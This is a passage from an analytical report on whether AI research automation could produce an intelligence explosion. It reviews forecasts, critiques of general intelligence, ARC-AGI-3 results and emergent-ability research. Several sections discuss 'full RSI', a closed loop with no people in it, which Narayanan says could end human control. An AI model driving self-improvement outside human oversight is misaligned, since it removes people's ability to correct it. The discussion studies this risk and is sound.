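Erdil traces the difference to how likely each of them thinks a *software-only singularity* is. In this scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of data, apart from what AI generates. Better AIs use those resources much more efficiently for research and so produce still better AIs. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude before it stops, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil does not think the evidence is good enough to consider this very likely.

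Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot, though he is somewhat uncertain. He thinks current weaknesses, such as how much data AI needs to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly.

The two forecasts are closer than they sound. Erdil's 20% means odds of one to four, and 50% means even odds. Someone who started with that 20% forecast would reach even odds after seeing evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Both men agree that the difference is not huge and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

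Their views of the longer term differ more. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Yet his median date for full automation is 2040, so he evidently does not regard beating every game as a sign that full automation is near. Patel's test of learning speed is harder, because an AI that needed enormous amounts of practice to beat every game on Steam could still fail it.

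METR's report is relevant to their disagreement, and Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, works out what it should change. He divides the loop into three stages:

1. Better AI supplies more research labour.
2. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.
3. More effort produces better AI.

Davidson now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously thought. The research labour available to Anthropic grew greatly while a public capability index rose by only about two years' worth of progress. He has slightly raised his estimate of the third stage because some of the recent speedup seems to have come from AI progress being easier than expected.

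The second stage matters most for Erdil's doubt, and Davidson has made only a minor update about it. Progress at Anthropic doubled without training compute growing any faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too, but it does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap the speedup at several times today's pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats the absence of any observed bottleneck as one of METR's central conclusions. But METR considered only the next 12 months and was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks.

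Davidson thinks that an explosion has become more likely but that it "could still go either way", which seems right. The report should make an explosion seem more likely to anyone who doubted that AI could speed up research at all. But Erdil doubts that the loop would keep going through many orders of magnitude on the same chips, and one doubling at one company whose compute was still growing is little evidence about that.

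### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of an explosion more thoroughly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They see AI as a normal technology like electricity or the internet, which means it can still transform society. They oppose treating it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Ord, Erdil and Davidson seem to have found one, since each takes both outcomes seriously.

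In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how far AI had automated the company's research and development, and some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was approaching. Narayanan replied that they were conflating six different things, none of which guarantees the next: delegating tasks, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion.

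Narayanan takes software engineering as a precedent. A year earlier, many people thought that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and engineers would become obsolete. Many companies have since basically reached that point. They still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects AI research to follow the same pattern, though he says the precedent doesn't guarantee it.

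Narayanan also worries about what he calls the *production–progress paradox*. Individual scientists have become more productive while, by most measures, science as a whole has slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who all use the same few models may end up with similar ideas. Progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so it is easy to optimise for productivity instead, which is visible at once. He also thinks that if AI did every task anyone could specify, people would still have to do the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise.

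METR's finding is the best counterargument to the software precedent. At Anthropic, more automation does seem to have led to faster progress, one of the steps Narayanan said we should not assume. AI research might also go differently from other software because an AI company can use a better model in its own research straight away, while most software companies have to wait for customers to adopt what they make. But METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal capability index, and a rise in that index may not be the kind of progress that Narayanan says we can recognise only later.

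Even if AI came to improve itself, Narayanan thinks superintelligence would not necessarily follow, because the bottlenecks are external to the AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he imagines people and AI achieving a "co-superintelligence" together. He is glad that people remain a bottleneck, since this helps them stay in control. But he thinks "full RSI", a closed loop with no people in it, could end that control and would be a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. His case for regulation is in slight tension with his forecast, because companies would not need a law to keep people involved if AI research could not do without them.

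## The view that narrow success says little about general intelligence

Most of the disagreement so far has been about speed, but some critics doubt link four itself because they think success in one field reveals little about general intelligence. A standard example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that it outperformed people at chess but could not apply that ability to any unrelated problem.

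Someone who believes the hypothesis can accept this view, since the hypothesis already allows a superhuman AI researcher to be narrow. Deep Blue could not build, or help people build, something more general than itself because it only played chess. To refute link four, a critic has to show that a superhuman AI researcher could not do so either.

### Mathematics and the choice of goals

The mathematician Adam Kucharski wrote *Solving maths won't solve intelligence* in June 2026 in response to recent developments in AI mathematics. An OpenAI model had just disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that however you arrange *n* points on a plane, only slightly more than *n* pairs can be exactly one unit apart. The model found arrangements with far more. Several startups were also working on AI that produces checkable proofs, and their pitch rested on the idea that a machine that masters mathematical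 reasoning can master intelligence.

Kucharski answers with the history of earlier attempts to make human judgement mathematical. The Prussian legal code of 1794 had over 17,000 articles and aimed to cover every possible situation. It left technical terms undefined, so readers often had to go back to Roman law. It still did not cover many cases, and judges, who could not use precedent, had to rely on their own interpretation. Parts of the French legal system counted fractions of a proof. Voltaire complained that eight pieces of hearsay, all echoing one groundless report, could add up to a full proof.

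Kucharski thinks many important decisions have no provably right answer. Even in programming, an epidemic model might run perfectly and still rest on assumptions that nobody could defend. He concludes that mathematics can help us reach our goals faster, but we can't use it to choose them.

This is a good answer to the startups but a weaker objection to the hypothesis, because people can choose the goals. An AI that has to halve the cost of training a model does not need to know what justice is. The Prussian example is also weak evidence that a machine can't learn judgement from examples. The code's drafters tried to write down in advance how to decide every case, whereas a language model learns from a huge number of cases that people have already decided.

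Kucharski's argument is more of a problem for reinforcement learning, which needs outcomes that can be scored. If nobody can say which of two legal rulings is better, the training program has nothing to reward. But lawyers disagree about rulings, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence, so a general system would only have to judge about as well as they do.

### Capability and intelligence

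Kucharski looks at what mathematics leaves out. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research center, make a more radical criticism in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They distinguish emergent *capability* from emergent *intelligence* and doubt that language models have the latter. Their criticism would apply even to an AI that had mastered law as well as mathematics.

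They take their idea of emergence from physics. A fluid consists of a vast number of molecules, but engineers can predict its flow from a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure, without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense means that a shorter description still predicts what the system will do, and it has little to do with surprise or sudden jumps in a score. A language model would have an emergent capability if it performed a task well because its network had organised itself in a new way that allowed a similarly compressed description.

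It is hard to establish from the outside whether an ability has emerged, especially when developers put so much human knowledge into a model. If training has in effect programmed a skill into the network piece by piece, the last piece might produce a sudden jump in performance without anything having emerged. One possible example of real emergence is OthelloGPT, a small network that researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. But another study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the network used it to choose moves is weak.

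Emergent intelligence also requires a system to use its compressed ideas to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse square law for gravity, electrostatics and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods for arithmetic but can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one into a new skill. A gifted mathematician may be bad at arithmetic but can explain more and more with a modest set of ideas. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less" and contrast it with doing "more with more".

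This is why they don't count a long list of skills as evidence of generality. Suppose two systems pass the same thousand tests, one with a separate mechanism for each test and the other by combining ten ideas in different ways. Only the second system gives us much reason to expect success on test 1,001. Adding another benchmark doesn't help, because a developer can always add another mechanism for it.

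Krakauer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of paired symbols. Through trial and error, both species slowly developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set was in use. People could also develop this pattern in minutes if someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has shown this kind of change in a language model. A model can immediately follow a new instruction in its prompt, which looks similar, but its parameters don't change.

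The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this view. Krakauer and colleagues expected language models to be extraordinarily useful on problems that need brute force, and the use of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem is a clear case of achieving more by using more resources.

However, a wasteful process can produce an efficient system. Evolution has no ideas and makes no analogies, yet it produced the human brain by trying variations for hundreds of millions of years. So an AI system needn't be efficient itself to build one that is. But evolution's success doesn't show that an AI company could complete a similar search, because the company has far less time and has to pay for every experiment. If Krakauer and colleagues are right about today's models, link four could still hold, but only if brute force can find a compact form of intelligence with the chips that companies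 can buy.

### Chollet on explosions and learning

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. He also claimed that our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would not achieve much. Mind Matters (2018) quotes his argument that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

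That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because billions of people had also lived without building an aeroplane before someone built the first one. And if intelligence belongs to civilisation, as Chollet says, we should ask what a civilisation can design, especially one that has added thousands of AIs that do research without tiring. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of his essay, argued that if human brains count as "highly specialised", so does an AI that specialises in improving itself, and that calling it specialised doesn't stop it from doing so.

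Chollet calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" in a later interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He expects no intelligence explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. This argument is about pace, since AI research could meet one bottleneck after another and still reach general intelligence more slowly.

His more important contribution to the debate is a 2019 definition that measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are. By this definition, someone who plays chess well after 100 games has shown more intelligence than a program that needed 10 million games to play equally well. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it by training a system on more data. On this view,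 we learn little about a system's intelligence from its solving a famous mathematics problem until we know how much it trained on similar problems.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks are designed to measure learning directly. The third version, released in March 2026, puts a system in a simple turn-based game with no stated rules or goal. The system sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and must discover what its actions do. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number people need on their first attempt.

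For a few months, the results were strong evidence for the critics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but did badly at the benchmark's small games. OpenAI then changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long sessions instead of losing parts of them, and its scores tripled. Sol now completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

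Later models improved much more. The table's March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
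| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A person playing the game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the last column seems the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

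These results seriously weaken the claim that AI can't learn anything unfamiliar quickly. They don't meet Patel's test, because the games are tiny compared with a commercial video game. They also don't fully measure what Chollet defined, because his definition accounts for prior knowledge and experience, while the score counts actions inside the game and leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice that went into the model beforehand.

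Some of the improvement comes from the software around the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on a much smaller open model that had no training on the test games. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training, and says none was decisive alone. This fits Chollet's claim that intelligence lies partly outside the brain, but it also supports the hypothesis, since designing better files and tools is engineering that a program can score.

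Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmarks, have not concluded that general intelligence has arrived. In a comment that Willison reproduces, Chollet regards passing even the first ARC-AGI as a low bar, because it shows some ability to adapt, while failing it shows almost none. At the end of 2025, Chollet said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization". A year later, according to Faisal, the foundation accepts that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. It plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027 to measure what it calls the *invention gap*, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

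The foundation has always presented each test as a measure of the remaining gap, though it could easily be accused of moving the goalposts. The new gap matters more for link four than the old one did, because an AI that learned games slowly might still be a superb AI researcher, while one that couldn't invent would leave people to supply any new idea that general intelligence requires. Ord has the same worry.

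### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning speed is the thing to measure, but they want to drop the word "general". They argue that people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. We call Magnus Carlsen good at chess because the rest of us are so bad at it. He may be the best human player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily.

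Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objects that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He thinks a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that in practice people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* as a better goal, meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They expect specialised systems to reach this goal first, because training on unrelated tasks can make a model worse at each of them. They argue that tasks as different as protein folding and folding laundry should be left to separate systems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best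 for every problem.

The theorem is not enough to support Goldfeder and colleagues' conclusion, because it covers every possible problem, including ones with no pattern to learn, while the tasks people do have much structure in common. They accept that learning several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. The model that solved the cycle double cover conjecture also finished a Pokémon game, so its abilities were not limited to mathematics.

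Their doubts about language models have also aged badly. LeCun has argued that if each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the probability that *n* tokens are all correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and a low chance of an error-free answer rules out success only if the model can't go back and correct its mistakes. The agents that worked through 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem evidently could correct theirs.

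If the paper is right about specialisation, that is a problem for the hypothesis, which predicts a single system with general ability. A company with an AI system that excels at AI research might do better to have it build a thousand specialised systems. The result would be closer to Drexler's collection of services than to a general mind.

The claim that people aren't general either is at least as much of a problem for the critics. If it is true, narrow minds have already built machines that can do a wider range of things than any one person can, and an AI's narrowness is no reason to think it couldn't do the same. An AI that specialises in AI research is also the sort of system that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, and they have given it the measurable goal of making other systems learn faster. If it succeeded completely, the resulting system could learn every kind of intellectual work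 that people do, which would meet this report's definition of general intelligence even if they prefer another name for it.

### What the "self" is

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. The phrase suggests a single system improving itself, but an AI company has models, training data, tests, software and staff, and improving one of them doesn't necessarily improve the rest. He cites a technical paper's claim that each improvement loop relies on a signal that stands in for human judgement. A test suite can provide that signal for code, but Salvaggio thinks current models can't produce equally good signals for every other part of the process.

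He also worries about a lack of variety. AI agents are usually copies of one model, so they tend to converge on the same tasks and ideas. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, where each pass amplifies the same sound until only noise is left. He thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a very different setup from a swarm of agents working on tasks that a program can grade.

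*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to make better AI, even if the result is an entirely new system and people still do almost all the work. Under this definition, the same system doesn't have to persist from one generation to the next, so a narrow system could build a successor quite unlike itself.

Salvaggio's point about signals is harder to answer. The Navier–Stokes result suggests that thousands of similar agents can find enough variety when they can reliably check which attempts have failed. No comparable check exists for generality. While people remain in the loop, they can notice that a model has improved only at its tests, and change the tests. A closed loop would need a score that rises only when a model becomes more general. ARC-AGI-3 was a careful attempt at such a score. The best result on it rose from under 1% to almost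 100% in about six months, but its creators still saw a gap and needed a new test to measure it.

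## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Some of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from changes in how OpenAI ran the test, although the rise looks like an ability appearing all at once. Researchers have similar doubts about many of the sudden jumps reported in language models. The dispute goes back to 2022 and bears on the first link in the hypothesis, that larger models gain abilities nobody trained them to have.

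### The evidence from 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) describe emergent abilities. On tests of these abilities, scores stay at the level of random guessing until training compute passes some threshold, then rise well above that level. Most of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems in its prompt and then has to solve a new one without further training.

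"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including history and law, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. Today's largest training runs are well past all these thresholds.

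The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google later beat chance with PaLM, which kept the same basic design but used about eight times as much compute. GPT-3 had been too small, though even its developers had suspected a limit of the method.

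The thresholds aren't fixed, however. A mid-sized PaLM model beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because Google trained it on better data. Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks by whether scores jumped or rose smoothly, and found no clear pattern in which kinds of task showed jumps. Scores jumped on relatively few mathematics tasks, which surprised them.

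### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
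| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 is a big improvement, but it barely shows in a score that counts only perfect answers. A model at 0.5 would have about a 91% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, so it would seem to have no ability at all. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 is a smaller improvement per token, yet it raises the score from 11% to 90%. The number of mistakes, shown in the last column, falls steadily throughout.

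The same reasoning connects the jump to the loss. If the loss per token is *ℓ*, the probability of a correct token is *e*^(−*ℓ*), and the probability of *n* correct tokens in a row is

*e*^(−*nℓ*).

The score stays close to zero while *ℓ* is much larger than 1/*n*, and it reaches 37% when *ℓ* equals 1/*n*. A smooth fall in loss can therefore produce a sharp rise in the score, which comes later for longer answers. Errors in real models aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the approximation matched the shape of the published jumps.

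"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the way answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. It kept the models' answers the same but replaced the all-or-nothing score with a count of how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. Measured this way, performance improved smoothly with model size. When the paper kept the strict score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. It also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

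The most quoted figure from Schaeffer and colleagues is that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under either exact match or multiple choice scoring. This figure is sometimes misread as the share of jumps that vanish when the score changes. To test whether jumps vanish, they had to rescore the tasks, which they did for GPT-3's arithmetic and for some tasks on which LaMDA had jumped.

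Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps disappear under a gentler score but thinks the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and knowing that 37 is closer than −2.591 isn't much use. He agrees that a smooth score would be very valuable if it let people predict when the strict one will rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. His own team had already found that the loss on six tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but this hadn't helped them predict the jumps. On one of those tasks, writing out words from phonetic symbols, even the loss had a large kink.

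Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* uses the example of an athlete to show how both sides can be right. As she trains, the height she can jump rises gradually, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost 100%. Measuring how high she can jump would make that change unsurprising. With a complicated task, though, we may not know what to measure, because nobody can break the task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it.

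Some jumps also remain under scores that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, using three scores: accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps on other tasks, so the effect of changing the score seems to depend on the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026.

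### Training the same model many times

Most charts of this kind show one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines a model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers up to 35 digits long, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that had not. The share of models in the successful group rose gradually with model size.

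To see how this produces a jump, suppose that successful models score 90%, failed ones score 0%, and the chance of success at three sizes is 30%, 50% and 70%. The average score rises evenly, from 27% to 45% to 63%. But a company that trains only one model at each size might see 0%, 0% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appeared at the third size. Another company with the same data and design might get 90% from its smallest model.

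These jumps don't come from the scoring. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure (the loss on the worst token in each answer), the runs still fell into two groups. They also found a true minimum size for the addition task. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers. Some runs succeeded with three layers, but a majority did so only in larger networks. A chart with one model per size can therefore make an ability seem to need a much bigger model than it does.

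The split is clearest in their grammar experiment, where models had to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that has barked can swim", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, giving "Can the dog that has barked swim?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, which gives an ungrammatical question. The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but those in the test fitted only the correct one. With one mixture of training data, models with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the wrong rule consistently.

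Training large language models from scratch to repeat this would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and randomised their final layers. They retrained the models on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, using 80 random seeds for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored nearly zero. At 10%, the runs split into two groups by score, and above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model's runs did not split at 10%.

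This result is weaker evidence about the models' knowledge than it seems. Guessing would score 25%, so a model that scores zero is not giving valid answers. The models differed mostly in whether they had learned the format of a multiple-choice exam. Still, the result shows that scores on a well-known benchmark can jump for reasons that have little to do with its subject. It also suggests that luck matters most for abilities that a model can only just learn, since the larger models in these experiments succeeded much more consistently.

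### What changes inside the network

Zhao and colleagues show that similar models can end up with different abilities, but not what differs inside them. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that difference in Pythia, a family of small open models whose developers saved copies of each model throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

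One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a single training run, the probability that a model assigned to the correct number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

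A transformer's attention is divided among many units called *heads*, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own pattern. Two of these heads at first spread their attention roughly evenly over the sequence. By the time the repetition ability appeared, one had begun to focus on the previous token and the other on the token to copy.

To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the copy saved just before the jump and replaced its attention patterns with those from the copy saved just after, leaving the rest of the earlier copy unchanged. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. They found the same thing with two other kinds of task, completing a pattern and working out which person a sentence refers to. This is much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the earlier copy could already do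 almost everything the task required except find the right information.

Experiments on artificial data help explain why that step takes so long. The models had to predict each cell in a row from a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention towards the correct cells, the models learned the task almost immediately. Adding attention heads also helped, possibly because each one is another chance to find the right pattern.

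This account can reconcile sudden abilities with smooth scaling laws. A model learns a huge number of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, so the overall loss, which averages over them, falls smoothly. Larger models tend to learn each skill sooner, so if training stops at a fixed point, some models will have learned a given skill and others won't, much as in the seed experiments.

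The tasks are elementary, and all the models have fewer than a billion parameters. The main analysis judged each ability by a single prompt, though a check with more prompts gave similar results. Nobody has shown that an ability such as designing a good experiment also depends on a few attention patterns. Krakauer and colleagues, who distinguish capability from intelligence, would ask for much more, but the study offers a small example of the internal reorganisation they think emergence requires.

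### Predicting abilities in advance

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why developers who can forecast a model's loss still struggle to forecast its exam results, even on multiple-choice tests. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose that, as a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while the probability of one wrong answer rises from 0.08 to 0.25. The larger model gets the question wrong because the wrong answer is now more probable than the right one, even though the right answer's probability has doubled.

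Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters, using five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the other options, this was true of only about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further, and the Brier score, though continuous, did not restore it. The 2023 paper is therefore of limited use to forecasters, because a score that rises smoothly on average can still be hard to predict. Predicting a multiple-choice score also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers.

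Another approach starts from the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They rely instead on evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities once they reach the same loss, whatever their size or design. If that is right, a researcher can compare two designs by their loss alone and expect the one with the lower loss to be more capable. But researchers can't tell from a future model's loss which new abilities it will have.

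The seed experiments also suggest the rule can't be exact. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the same Qwen model 80 times, the training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but the MMLU results split into two clusters. Evidently, two models can have very similar losses and still differ in whether they have an ability, at least when that ability is near its threshold.

Even forecasts of the loss need more care than they usually get. Lourie and colleagues used models with 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as how much each step adjusts the network. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, but got an accurate one with 256. Trying hundreds of settings on tiny models is tedious,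 takes little compute and is easy to score, so it is an obvious job for AI agents. If agents do it well, they could improve forecasts as well as models.

A more direct way to look for an ability before it appears is to train models further on the relevant task. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work by Snell and others, who did this and found that the jump in ability could then come at a smaller model size. Apparently some smaller models were large enough to have the ability but had been trained on too few examples of it. If a little extra training produces an ability in today's model, a larger model may well acquire it without that training, so developers can treat the result as a warning sign.

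Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used models' sizes and their results on many tests to estimate a few underlying abilities. The method predicted scores on tests left out of the analysis better than one based on scaling laws alone. It should help evaluators who have results on some benchmarks and want to predict results on others. It can't do much to help predict an ability that no existing model has shown, which is the case that matters most to anyone worried about surprises.

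### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that learn from text, while much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that a model gained from its original training on text, then link one is stronger than it looks. If reinforcement learning creates those abilities, then they are mostly ones that developers trained for.

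If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no success to reward, unless the developer also rewards partial progress or starts with easier problems. But a very weak ability may be enough. A model that solves a problem once in every 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and training can then reinforce whatever worked. If the trained model solves the problem nine times out of ten, someone could fairly say that the ability was there all along. For most users, though, an assistant that is right 1% of the time doesn't have the ability in any useful sense.

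The two are even harder to separate in longer tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.9 to 0.99. The model could already do every step fairly well, so the training has created nothing new at that level. But the chance of completing the whole task rises from about one in 38,000 to 37%. The disagreement over reinforcement learning is therefore partly the same as the one over scoring, because the answer depends on whether we count steps or finished tasks.

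*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, says that reinforcement learning and search can "elicit" a shift from following procedures to planning a strategy, which would be more than an improvement in reliability. This could be described as drawing out an existing ability if the model had already met such strategies in its training text, or as creating a new one if it had never used them to solve a problem. To tell which, researchers would need to give the original model a very large number of attempts and see whether it ever produced the same kind of solution. Even this test would be inconclusive for the hardest problems, because researchers could not distinguish a success rate of one in a billion from zero.

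The distinction matters less for the hypothesis than it first appears, because reinforcement learning can also produce unplanned abilities. A developer might train a model on one kind of task and find that it has become good at another.

### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

This seems to have happened with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them that Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. According to Rathod (2026), Anthropic's security team said it had not explicitly trained these skills, which had emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

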